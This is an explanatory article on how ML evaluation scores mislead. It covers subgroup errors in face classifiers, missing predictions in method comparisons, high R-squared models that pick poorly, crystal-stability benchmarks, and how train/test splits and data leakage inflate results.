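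Darker-skinned women account for about 61 per cent of IBM's errors. Buolamwini and Gebru had balanced their portraits by gender and skin type. In IJB-A, a face benchmark that the US government released in 2015, only 4.4 per cent of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4 per cent were lighter-skinned men. If the portraits had matched that mix and IBM's error rate within each group had stayed the same, its overall error rate would have been 5.1 per cent instead of 12.1. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with a test that has only light-skinned faces, on which accuracy would rise sharply without any change to the program.

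Splitting the cases by only one characteristic can still hide much of the problem. Face++ had an error rate of 21.3 per cent for all women and 16.5 per cent for all darker-skinned people. The 34.5 per cent error rate for darker-skinned women appeared only when the cases were split by both characteristics.

Portraits from some African parliaments were of lower quality, which could have explained part of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analysed South Africa separately, because its image quality was consistent and both skin types were well represented. Face++ misclassified 36.0 per cent of the darker-skinned women in the South African portraits and none of the lighter-skinned people. These rates apply only to the 2017 versions of the programs, as all three companies released more accurate ones within months of the study.

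Readers can rarely do such a breakdown themselves, because it requires the result for each test case. Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis that found only 4 per cent of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results.

### When a method returns no prediction

A method's overall score can also improve because it gives no answer in the hardest cases. Suppose a second surrogate for the machine is identical at levels A to C but returns nothing at level D, perhaps because its calculation fails to converge. If the evaluator leaves those cases out, the second surrogate's RMSE is 0.70 °C and its R-squared is 0.995, assuming the same standard deviation. It then scores better than the first surrogate, which did return predictions at level D.

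Comparisons of several methods have the same problem. Wünsch, Herrmann and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the handling of method failure in comparison studies*, illustrate it with invented accuracies for three methods on four datasets. They leave open how to average the methods with missing results. The last three rows show three ways of doing it:

| | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
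| Dataset 1 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Dataset 2 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Dataset 3 | no result | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Dataset 4 | 0.78 | 0.76 | no result |
| Average of available results | 0.843 | 0.838 | 0.850 |
| Average on datasets 1 and 2 only | 0.875 | 0.895 | 0.865 |
| Average with method 2 filling the gaps | 0.833 | 0.838 | 0.828 |

Method 2 is the only method that completed every dataset, but it ranks last when accuracy is averaged over each method's available results, because the other two each lack a result for a dataset on which accuracy was low. On the two datasets that all three methods completed, the ranking is exactly reversed.

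Using only the shared cases is fairer. In *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), which compares methods for predicting how long patients survive, around 50 combinations of method and dataset failed. The causes included time limits, memory limits and numerical errors, and the failures clustered in particular methods and kinds of dataset. The main analysis uses every successful run, and a second one uses only the datasets that all the methods completed, as a check. But the shared cases may be the easy ones. In the table, they exclude both datasets with low accuracy.

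Another option is to fill in the missing scores. *AMLB* (2022), a benchmark of tools that build machine-learning models automatically, gives a failed tool the score it would get by always predicting a constant, which is the mean for a numerical target. This penalty is harsh because most tools score much better when they work. *AMLB* considered using the score of a random forest, a strong standard method, but decided that this would unfairly reward tools that crash.

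Wünsch and colleagues think filling in scores is usually inappropriate, and prefer to evaluate what a real user would do after a failure. If that user would switch to method 2, the last row of the table gives the accuracy they would get. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (2024), a review of current practice, objects that such a score no longer measures the original method alone. This matters little to someone choosing a procedure to use, as long as the fallback is realistic. A developer who wants to know whether a tool is reliable also needs its failure rate.

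Many studies don't report how often a method produces a result. Wünsch and colleagues cite a review in which only 12 of 85 relevant articles reported how often the methods converged. *Geometry-Aware Smoothing Selection for Noisy Scattered Surface Reconstruction* compares surface-reconstruction methods and does report coverage alongside accuracy. One of the methods, cubic interpolation, gives no prediction outside the area that the training points enclose, and on average it covered only 51.5 per cent of the artificial test points.

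A failure rate can also mislead. In the same study, a method that fits every training point exactly had a negative R-squared in 68 per cent of its tests on water-quality data. It returned no valid prediction in the other 32 per cent, so those tests were not successes either.

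## Does higher accuracy lead to better choices?

When Kane and colleagues used their neural network to search for the best settings of an electron source, the simulation gave an energy spread twice as large as the network had predicted. Such disappointments are common when people use a model to choose. A chemist may score a million molecules and make ten, and an engineer may compare thousands of designs and build one. The errors that matter are those on the few candidates the model ranks highest, and those that keep good candidates from ranking that high. A score on randomly drawn test cases is a poor measure of these errors, because a candidate is more likely to rank near the top if the model overestimates how good it is.

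### A worthless pick with an R-squared of 0.99

*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) proves that a model with an R-squared very close to 1 can still lead to the worst possible choice. Suppose there are 484 candidates, half worth 1 and half worth 0. A model predicts 1.1 for one of the worthless candidates and the exact value for all the others. Its R-squared is 0.99, but choosing the candidate with the highest prediction yields a value of 0.

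The total squared error is 1.1², or 1.21. Predicting the mean, 0.5, for every candidate would give 484 × 0.25 = 121. R-squared is therefore 1 − 1.21/121 = 0.99, and RMSE is 0.05. But the worthless candidate has the highest prediction, so someone using the model to choose would pick it. Someone choosing at random would have an even chance of getting a candidate worth 1.

The same construction works for any R-squared below 1. If the model predicts a value of 1 + β for the worthless candidate, the construction needs at least 4(1 + β)²/(1 − R²) candidates to dilute the error enough to reach that R-squared. With β = 0.1, an R-squared of 0.999 requires 4,840 candidates. The proof shows that a model with a high R-squared can choose a worthless candidate, but not how often this happens. This particular failure is also easy to avoid by testing the model's top two candidates, because the second is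 worth 1.

A model with a terrible R-squared can also lead to the best choice. Suppose two candidates are worth 0 and 1, and a model predicts 0 and 11. The model picks the better candidate, but its total squared error is 100, compared with 0.5 for predicting the mean, so its R-squared is −199.

Comparing two models' scores does not help either. Suppose a second model's predictions for the 484 candidates are all wrong by 0.05, some too high and some too low. It has the same RMSE as the first model, 0.05, and the same R-squared, 0.99. But its predictions never exceed 0.05 for a worthless candidate or fall below 0.95 for a good one, so its pick is worth 1. MAE would favour the wrong model, since it is 0.002 for the first and 0.05 for the second. Ma and Zhao prove more generally that, for any set of more than four candidates, two models can have equal mean squared error while one picks the best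 candidate and the other loses as much as possible.

A model must rank candidates in the right order to choose well. Its pick will be within a margin d of the best candidate in every possible set if and only if it never reverses two candidates whose true values differ by more than d. A model that reversed such a pair would choose badly from a set containing only those two. Without such reversals, the best candidate in any set outranks every candidate more than d below it, so the model never picks one of those.

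### Why the winner disappoints

Each prediction is the candidate's true value plus an error. The candidate with the highest prediction tends to have both a high true value and a positive error. Screening more candidates makes it more likely that at least one has a large positive error, even though the model's typical error stays the same.

The effect is easiest to see when all the candidates are equally good, because the largest error then decides the winner. Ma and Zhao give bounds on how much the model over-predicts the winner, on average, among N candidates:

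- At most 2σ√(ln N), if the errors average zero and their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. This holds even if the errors are correlated.
- At least (1 − 1/e) σ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), if the candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and normal. Here Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/N.

The third column below gives the actual average for equally good candidates with independent normal errors:

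| Candidates screened | Lower bound | Average over-prediction of the winner | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81σ | 1.54σ | 3.03σ |
| 100 | 1.47σ | 2.51σ | 4.29σ |
| 1,000 | 1.95σ | 3.24σ | 5.26σ |
| 1,000,000 | 3.00σ | 4.86σ | 7.43σ |

The growth is slow. Going from a thousand candidates to a million makes the over-prediction only 1.5 times as large.

Candidates usually do differ, and then part of the winner's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a study of systems that repeatedly adopt the best-scoring change to a language model, gives a formula for this case. If the scores have no shared bias, the expected over-prediction is:

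(1 − h²) × (standard deviation of the scores) × κ

Here h² is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from true differences, and κ is the number in the third column of the table. Suppose 1,000 candidates have normally distributed true values with a standard deviation of 1, and the model adds independent normal errors. With an R-squared of 0.99, the model over-predicts the winner by only 0.03. With an R-squared of 0.5, it predicts that the winner is 3.97 above average when the true figure is 2.65. So a very high R-squared protects the user when errors are independent and normal, whereas the worthless pick among 484 candidates required a single error 22 times the RMSE.

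In the second case, multiplying every prediction's distance from the average by two thirds would correct the winner's predicted value but would not change which candidate wins.

*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces this effect to 1971 work on auctions, in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value, and to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler on the "optimizer's curse" in decision-making. Ma and Zhao measured an example while searching for good settings for a machine-learning method. A surrogate trained only on poor settings predicted a score of 0.43 for the settings it selected, which actually scored 0.34. The difference was 22 per cent of the range of scores.

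### A test on 432 models

To find out how often R-squared misleads in practice, Ma and Zhao used three tasks for which they had the true value of every candidate. The candidates were themselves machine-learning designs, and their value was how well they performed after training:

- 1,152 settings of gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, on diabetes data
- 576 settings of a support-vector classifier, on breast cancer data
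- 15,625 neural network designs for recognizing images, from a public benchmark called NAS-Bench-201

Ma and Zhao fitted 432 surrogates of six kinds, such as random forests and ridge regression, to between 40 and 400 candidates each. They trained half of the surrogates on a random sample and the rest only on candidates from the worse-performing half, as might happen when a laboratory's records contain no outstanding designs. They then repeatedly drew 100 candidates at random, used each surrogate to pick the one with the best predicted value, and recorded the loss, meaning the true value of the best candidate minus that of the pick.

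One study compared R-squared with a test that imitates the selection process. In each round, the surrogate model ranks a random set of candidates, and the tester draws one more candidate at random. The test counts how often the new candidate is better than the top-ranked one by more than a fixed margin. Each round requires two true evaluations, one for each of these two candidates.

The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the surrogates matched their ranking by average loss. A rank correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would be no relation:

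| Task and training data | R-squared | Selection test | Selection test, 120 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting, random sample | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Gradient boosting, worse half | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Support-vector classifier, random sample | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Support-vector classifier, worse half | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Neural network designs, random sample | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
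| Neural network designs, worse half | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

Each row covers 72 surrogates, so the figures are uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.33 runs from 0.08 to 0.54. For the neural network designs, however, the intervals for R-squared and the selection test don't overlap.

The high correlations for the selection test are less impressive than they look because, as Ma and Zhao acknowledge, the test is a trial run of what it is meant to predict. The figures in the third column also come from many more rounds than most users could run. With 120 rounds, the correlations are lower but still higher than those for R-squared in every row.

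Even 120 rounds need 240 true evaluations, more than any surrogate for the first two tasks had for training. The support-vector task has only 576 candidates, so with 2.4 times as many evaluations a user could test all of them and not need a surrogate. The test makes more sense for a search through millions of candidates. Its result also needs some interpretation, because even a perfect model would fail a round whenever the new candidate is better than everything in the set.

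Checking random candidates did not show how often a model would over-predict the candidate it chose. Two ridge regressions for the support-vector task, built in the same way, over-predicted 24.7 and 25.2 per cent of random candidates by more than the margin. When each chose from 1,000 random draws, the first never over-predicted its choice by that much, and the second always did. These rates are so extreme partly because there are only 576 candidate settings. A set of 1,000 draws has an 82 per cent chance of including any given setting, so each regression kept choosing the same few.

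### Crystals near the stability threshold

Some users want every candidate that passes a threshold, not just the best one. In the search for new materials, the threshold is stability. A crystal is stable if no combination of competing materials with the same overall composition has a lower energy. To test this, researchers measure how far the crystal's energy lies above or below the convex hull, the boundary formed by the lowest energies that known materials can reach. They measure this distance in electronvolts (eV) per atom, and a crystal on or below the hull counts as stable. The standard way to calculate the energy, density functional theory (DFT), is slow, so researchers use machine-learning models to choose which crystals to run it on.

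Matbench Discovery is a public benchmark for these models. Its main test set has 215,488 crystals, of which 32,942 are stable. In the published results, Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions*, report both average errors and how well each model identifies stable crystals. Precision is the share of crystals a model calls stable that really are. Recall is the share of stable crystals that it finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. These are some of the older models:

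| Model | MAE (eV per atom) | R-squared | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGCNN | 0.138 | −0.60 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| CGCNN+P | 0.113 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| MEGNet | 0.130 | −0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| BOWSR | 0.118 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| MACE-MP-0 | 0.057 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The first four models form two pairs, which the preprint *Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2024) describes in more detail. CGCNN+P is CGCNN with slightly distorted crystals added to its training data. BOWSR uses MEGNet to search for the lowest-energy arrangement of atoms. Both changes reduced the average error and raised R-squared, but made the models worse at identifying stable crystals. CGCNN and MEGNet had larger average errors than a model that always predicts the mean, yet their precision was almost three times the 0.15 that random guessing achieves.

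MACE-MP-0, from 2023, was much more accurate, but 42 per cent of the crystals it predicted to be stable were not. Its average error of 0.057 eV would not change the classification of a crystal 0.3 eV above the hull, but an underestimate of that size would make a crystal 0.02 eV above the hull look stable. Many test crystals lie that close to the hull. Riebesell and colleagues attribute CGCNN+P's poor classification to a sharper peak in its predictions near the threshold, where even small errors can put a crystal in the wrong class.

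Errors near the threshold also don't cancel out. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CrystalJev*, an analysis of 65 models on the benchmark, found 1.6 times as many crystals in the first 0.025 eV above the hull as in the first 0.025 eV below it. More unstable crystals are therefore in a position to cross the line by mistake. If the number of crystals grows in proportion to e^(κE) with their distance E from the hull, and a model's errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation s, then for a crystal predicted to lie exactly on the hull:

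P(stable) = Φ(−κs)

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Kang and colleagues estimate κ at 14.5 per eV. With s = 0.03 eV, the formula gives 33 per cent, close to the 34 per cent they report for the actual mix of crystals. So even a model with no overall bias would be wrong about two out of three crystals that it places on the line. The old models were biased as well. Riebesell and colleagues suspect that this was because stable crystals were over-represented in the training data.

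R-squared also depends on which energy the modeller scores. The benchmark's hull is fixed, so an error in a crystal's formation energy (the energy of forming it from its elements) equals the error in its distance from the hull. Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* notes that MAE is therefore the same for both targets. R-squared differs because the targets have different spreads. If formation energies had a standard deviation of 1 eV, instead of the 0.184 eV of the distances, MACE-MP-0's R-squared would be 0.99 instead of 0.70, though the model would classify crystals no better.

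### Testing only the top of the list

Few laboratories test every crystal that a model predicts to be stable. They usually start with the lowest predicted energies and stop when the budget runs out, so they avoid most of the mistakes near the threshold. One model in the 2025 results, eqV2 S DeNS, had a precision of 0.77 overall but about 0.97 on the 10,000 crystals it predicted to be most stable.

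The best model for choosing a short list of candidates can differ from the best one for a long list. CHGNet, another model from 2023, has a higher MAE than MACE-MP-0 (0.063 against 0.057 eV) and lower precision overall. But Kang and colleagues found that 99 per cent of its 1,000 most confident picks were stable, compared with 86 per cent for MACE-MP-0. A laboratory with the budget for 1,000 DFT calculations would therefore have done better with CHGNet.

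Newer models have reduced the problem considerably. On the Matbench Discovery leaderboard in late November 2026, the top model was DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT, with an MAE of 0.017 eV, an R-squared of 0.87 and a precision of 0.93, which means that about 7 per cent of the crystals it predicted to be stable were not. Some of this progress may not carry over to unfamiliar crystals, because 99.4 per cent of the test crystals have a counterpart in Alexandria, a database that supplied the newest models' training data.

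*How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (2026) also reports a model with low precision. The model finds 84 per cent of stable alloy structures, but only 31 per cent of the structures it predicts to be stable actually are. *FP-DeErr* (2026), a method for analysing the errors of such models, therefore checks separately whether a model finds the same lowest point on the hull as DFT.

Kang and colleagues also generated 8,000 candidate crystals that were in neither the benchmark nor the Materials Project, the database that supplies the benchmark's hull. They ran DFT calculations on the 100 that ORB v3, a 2025 model, ranked highest. Of these, 98 were stable by the benchmark's definition, slightly below the forecast of 99.9. When they added known materials from Alexandria to the hull, only 52 were still stable. A better score for the model's energy predictions would not have prevented this drop,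 because it came from gaps in the reference data.

### When was R-squared still a useful guide?

R-squared separates weak models from strong ones fairly well on the current leaderboard. Of the 49 models listed, the five with the lowest F1 also have the lowest R-squared. It is less useful for comparing good models. ORB v3 and MatterSim v1 5M have the same MAE, 0.024 eV. MatterSim has the higher R-squared, 0.86 against 0.82, but ORB v3 has the higher F1, 0.91 against 0.86. ORB v3's larger errors probably fall mostly on crystals so far from the hull that the errors don't change whether the crystals are classified as stable.

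In Ma and Zhao's experiment, R-squared was most useful for the two tasks with gradient boosting settings, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.80. They describe these tasks as smooth, with few inputs. R-squared was much less useful for the neural network designs, which are combinations of separate choices. Ma and Zhao add that a user cannot tell from R-squared alone which situation applies.

A model that is too poor a guide to make the choice itself can still suggest useful options, provided that true evaluations decide the outcome. In one search, Ma and Zhao used a surrogate to propose gradient boosting settings but recommended only settings they had evaluated. They reached their target after 94 evaluations, compared with 204 when they chose settings at random.

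Correcting predictions helps most at the top of the ranking. In a simulated task with 12,000 candidates, Ma and Zhao started from perfect predictions and inflated some of them until the model failed their selection test. They then replaced predictions with true values, starting from the highest prediction, and the model passed again after 50 to 530 corrections. In random order, 6,400 corrections were not enough in any of the cases they tried.

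## What does the split between training and test data decide?

The newest crystal-stability models may score highly partly because their training data closely resemble the test crystals. A test score is a fair estimate of performance on future cases only if those cases resemble the training data about as much as the test cases do. The modeller controls how closely the test cases resemble the training data by choosing which cases to hold out.

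### Ten measurements at every site

Suppose researchers measure the soil at many sites, ten times at each. Every measurement is the sum of a site effect, which has a variance of 9 across sites, and measurement noise, which has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 10. Values at one site don't help predict values at another. The model's only inputs are map coordinates, and it copies the value of the nearest training case.

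If the researchers pick a fifth of the measurements at random as the test set, almost every test case has siblings from the same site in the training set. The chance that all nine siblings also landed in the test set is less than one in a million. The copied value has the same site effect as the test case, so the error is just the difference between two noise terms, with a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. If the researchers hold out whole sites instead, the copied value comes from a different site, and the error also includes the difference between two site effects:

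- Random split: R² = 1 − 2/10 = 0.8
- Whole sites held out: R² = 1 − (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/10 = −1

Both scores are correct, but they apply to different uses of the model. A researcher who plans an eleventh measurement at the same sites can expect an R-squared of 0.8. One who plans to visit new sites can expect −1, and would do better to predict the mean than to use the model. If a share p of future measurements come from new sites, R-squared will be 0.8 − 1.8p, which falls to 0 when p is about 44 per cent.

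Improving the model's random-split score would barely help at new sites. Averaging eight siblings instead of copying one would raise that score to 0.89, but the score at new sites would rise only from −1 to −0.91.

### Which future does each split imitate?

Modellers often rotate the test set so that every case gets a turn. In K-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into K parts, hold out each part in turn, train on the rest and combine the results. They can form the parts in several ways:

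| Split | Cases held out together | Future use it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random share of all cases | More cases from the same sites, patients or materials |
| Grouped | Every case from certain sites, patients or families of molecules | A site, patient or family with no earlier data |
| Spatial | Every case in certain areas | Mapping places far from any measurement |
| Time-ordered | Every case after a certain date | Predicting future cases from past ones |
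| Leave-one-cluster-out | Every case in one cluster of similar inputs | Searching among kinds of case that the training data lack |
| Target-range | The cases with the most extreme target values | Searching for values beyond any on record |

A leave-one-cluster-out split is like a grouped split, except that an algorithm finds the groups. *Big-Data Science in Porous Materials* (2020), a review, credits the method to Meredig and colleagues, who wanted to test whether models can extrapolate to new materials. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) uses both a grouped and a target-range split, because a laboratory may want a new family of materials or a better member of a known family. The grouped split holds out whole structural families whose target values fall within the training range, while the target-range split holds out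 materials from known families whose target values fall outside that range.

The choice of split affects some models far more than others. Witman and Schindler (2024), in *MatFold*, retrained the same models under a series of splits. One was a neural network that predicts the energy needed to remove an atom from a crystal, with a dataset of 1,670 examples from only 250 crystals. The random split understated its MAE by about 30 per cent for crystals made from a new combination of elements. For crystals containing an element absent from the training data, the MAE was about 2.5 times the random-split figure.

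Witman and Schindler's second dataset has 58,332 surfaces cut from 3,716 crystals, and the target is the energy needed to pull an electron out of the surface. Holding out whole crystals raised the MAE by only 17 per cent, from 94 to about 110 thousandths of an electronvolt, even though the dataset has about 15 surfaces per crystal and so resembles the repeated-sites example. Witman and Schindler suggest that the target depends strongly on the element in the top layer of atoms, which the model had usually seen in other crystals. Related cases in the training set inflate a score only to the extent that they supply information the other training cases can't.

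Holding out elements raised this second model's MAE by 59 per cent, and holding out crystal symmetries raised it by 133 per cent. But for the neural network, unseen elements were harder than unseen symmetries, so the strictest split can differ between models.

### Leakage

Under the random split, the soil model would mislead anyone who wanted predictions for new sites, because the training data contain information that would not be available there. This is a form of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from the way researchers collect, sample or process their data. They list eight types:

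- The study has no separate test set.
- Researchers process the training and test data together, for example when they fill in missing values.
- They use the test data to help choose the inputs.
- The same case appears in both sets.
- The model uses an input it should not have, such as a patient's blood-pressure drugs when the task is to diagnose high blood pressure.
- The model trains on data from after the period it has to predict.
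- Training and test cases depend on each other, for example because they come from the same patient.
- The test set does not represent the population that the claim is about. One autism study left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

Dependence between training and test cases counts as leakage only if the claim is about cases without that dependence. The soil model's score of 0.8 would be affected by leakage in a paper about new sites, but would be valid in a paper about repeat visits.

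Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 fields, which found leakage or related errors in 294 papers. They also checked studies that claimed complex models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a much older method. All of these studies had leakage, and the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These counts depend on which fields someone has checked, so they don't show how common the errors are. Most of the reviews looked only at the text of the papers, not the code, so they probably missed some errors.

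Two studies from 2026 measure how much different types of leakage matter. Both use the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, compared a leaky and a clean version of the same analysis 600 times, on eight datasets:

| Leak | Average change in AUC |
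|---|---|
| Replacing each category with its average outcome, test cases included | +0.024 |
| Choosing inputs with the help of test outcomes | +0.019 |
| Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training set | +0.015 |
| Rescaling inputs using the test data | 0.000 |
| Filling in missing values using the test data | −0.001 |

The first leak raised the AUC even though Sharma had assigned the categories at random, so they carried no real information. A test case's own outcome is included in its category's average, and it affects the average more when the category is small. In a version of the experiment with logistic regression, the AUC rose by 0.059 with about two cases per category, but only by 0.006 with fifty.

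Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran similar comparisons on 2,047 datasets and also found that rescaling makes almost no difference. Both studies mainly use random splits, so their small averages don't cover the kind of dependence in the soil example. In a separate test on 14 datasets with genuine dates, Roth found that random splits raised the AUC by an average of 0.023 compared with time-ordered ones.

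Some leaks are hard to spot because they come through legitimate inputs. *Clever Materials* (2026) shows that a material's chemistry can reveal bibliographic details of the publication that reported it. In some tasks, predictions of the material's properties from those details were almost as accurate as a conventional model's, but the details did not help predict battery capacity. A model that relies on this shortcut would score well on a random split without having learned much chemistry. *Clever Materials* recommends grouped and time-ordered splits as one check.

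### The dispute over forest maps

Ecologists have argued most about spatial splits. Roberts, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues (2017) warned that cross-validation seriously understates errors when it ignores structure in space, time or family relationships. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) tested the kind of model behind widely used maps of forest biomass, the mass of living trees per hectare.

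One study used inventories of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries to estimate forest biomass in about 60,000 squares, each one kilometre wide. It trained a random forest to predict that biomass from satellite images, climate and terrain. In ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, R-squared was 0.53 and the RMSE was 56.5 tonnes per hectare. When the squares were grouped into 44 spatial clusters and one cluster was held out at a time, R-squared fell to 0.14 and the RMSE rose to 77.5 tonnes per hectare. That was only about 5 per cent lower than the RMSE of 82 tonnes per hectare from always predicting the training mean.

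Biomass is similar in squares up to about 120 km apart, so a random test square usually has informative neighbours in the training set. To measure their effect, Ploton and colleagues tested one square at a time and removed all training squares within a set distance of it. R-squared was 0.50 with nothing removed, about 0.15 at 50 km and almost zero beyond 100 km. A second model, given only map coordinates, did about as well at every distance. The first model had apparently used its satellite and climate data mostly as a proxy for location.

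Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that spatial cross-validation tests only places far from the training data, whereas a real map also includes many places close to it. Removing whole areas can also remove whole types of environment, so the model has to predict for conditions absent from its training data.

For their experiment, they treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, so they could calculate a model's exact RMSE over the whole area. They drew 500 training squares in three different ways, repeated this 500 times, and compared the exact RMSE with several estimates:

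| Method of estimating RMSE | Training squares spread over the area | Training squares in clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Random cross-validation | Nearly right | Too optimistic |
| Spatial cross-validation | Too pessimistic | Too pessimistic |
| Separate random sample of 500 squares | Right on average | Right on average |

The last row is their recommendation. In a probability sample, every place on the map has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Some sampled places will be close to training data and others far away, in about the same proportions as on the map itself, so the similarity of neighbouring places doesn't bias the result.

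The experiment supports Wadoux and colleagues on the method, but it doesn't justify the R-squared of 0.53. The African inventories lie in dense clusters with large gaps between them, and Wadoux and colleagues' own results show that random cross-validation is too optimistic for data like that. The Amazon map is also the output of a model, so the experiment compares ways of estimating accuracy and doesn't show how well satellites measure biomass. The R-squared for the whole African map is probably between 0.14 and 0.53.

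A probability sample requires new fieldwork, and it estimates the average accuracy over the whole map. Someone interested in a valley 100 km from the nearest inventory would learn more from Ploton and colleagues' results at that distance.

Ecologists have since developed methods that match the split to the map. One of them, nearest neighbour distance matching, measures how far each place on the map is from the closest training case, then removes training cases around each test case until the test distances have the same distribution. If half of a map's squares were next to an inventory, a quarter were 50 km away and a quarter were beyond 100 km, the figures of Ploton and colleagues would give an R-squared for the map of about 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.29, assuming that biomass varies equally at each distance.

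### When extrapolation tests are really interpolation

Test cases can still resemble the training data when a whole category is held out. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports over 700 tests that each left out one group of materials, such as all those containing a certain element. ALIGNN, a neural network, had an R-squared above 0.95 in 85 per cent of the tests that left out an element. A much simpler model based on decision trees reached that level in 68 per cent.

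To explain these results, Li and colleagues looked at how densely the training data cover the input space around each test material. Another research group had trained models on simpler materials and presented their accurate predictions for materials with five or more elements as an emergent ability of large models. Li and colleagues found that 92 per cent of materials with five or more elements lie in well-covered areas, so the test mostly measures interpolation. By contrast, when they left oxygen compounds out of the training data from one database, 87 per cent of those compounds were outside the covered areas. R-squared was close to 0 for the compounds outside these areas and above 0.9 for at least some of the other oxygen compounds.

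An R-squared of 0.95 is a lenient standard here, because the energies of different materials vary widely. On a random split of the same database, ALIGNN's R-squared was 0.996. If the spread of the target is the same, an R-squared of 0.95 means an RMSE 3.5 times as large.

*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) found the same pattern with other properties. It combined five datasets, four kinds of neural network and 15 rules for holding out materials, which gave 264 usable tests. The error was higher on the held-out group than on familiar materials in only 153 of them. On two of the datasets, leave-one-cluster-out splits gave about the same error for the held-out cluster as for familiar materials. An earlier study it cites found errors up to five times as large on some cluster-based splits, so results vary a lot between datasets.

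A low error on the held-out group doesn't prove that the group resembles the training data, because its targets may be easier to predict. A fairer comparison would test two models on the same cases, one trained on similar cases and one not.

Genuine extrapolation can change which model is best. Li and colleagues' models had the most difficulty with hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen compounds. A plain random forest ranked first or second on these compounds, although its scores on random splits were the worst or nearly the worst. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (2025) also finds that models that score well on familiar molecules don't always score well on unfamiliar ones, and recommends choosing models with tests that match the intended use.

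The split can also change whether more data helps. When Li and colleagues left hydrogen compounds out of the training set and increased it from ten thousand to a million materials, the error on those compounds rose fivefold. The extra data apparently made the model fit the chemistry of other elements more closely. Witman and Schindler found that more data improved their vacancy model on new combinations of known elements but not on unseen elements.

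### New drug molecules

Chemists who look for drugs often hold out whole scaffolds. A scaffold is the framework of rings at a molecule's core, and molecules that share one tend to behave alike. *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026) compares random and scaffold splits for a model that predicts three properties from a molecule's structure:

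| Property | RMSE, random split | RMSE, scaffold split | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility in water | 1.08 | 1.49 | 38% |
| Energy of moving into water | 1.70 | 3.11 | 83% |
| Preference for oil over water | 0.88 | 0.91 | 4% |

The study suggests that the last property depends mostly on small groups of atoms, which occur on many different scaffolds.

Even scaffold splits can be too easy, because two nearly identical molecules can have different scaffolds. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) cites tests on 60 cancer cell lines in which scaffold splits gave much better scores than splits based on clusters of similar molecules. But as with the forest maps, the strictest test isn't necessarily the most accurate. The survey also cites Sheridan, who found that very strict splits are too pessimistic and that time-ordered splits give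 the most realistic estimate of accuracy on future compounds. A likely reason is that chemists often make variants of compounds they already know.

A strict split is still useful for searching among unusual molecules. *Beyond Scaffold Splits* (2026) ranks scaffolds by their distance from the typical scaffold and from their ten nearest neighbours, then holds out the most remote ones, which contain about a fifth of the molecules. For comparison, it also makes an ordinary scaffold split with the same groups and proportions. Because the two test sets are the same size, any difference between the scores comes from which molecules are in each set.

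Other models predict how a drug molecule binds to a protein. *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* found that a standard training database overlapped with the benchmark used to test such models. Retraining leading models without the overlap lowered their benchmark scores substantially. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* tested four newer methods, which predict the shape of the protein and the drug together, on 2,600 complexes. The methods were clearly more accurate on complexes similar to their training data.

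*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports more encouraging results. Three co-folding methods put between 90 and 92 per cent of the molecules in the right part of the protein, compared with 80 per cent for an older method, and they could be accurate even for molecules unlike those they had trained on. However, all of these molecules bind to a single protein, so the test imitates a search for new drugs against one target and doesn't show how the methods would do on an unfamiliar protein. The criterion was also looser, requiring only that the centre of the molecule be within 2.5 ångströms of its true position.

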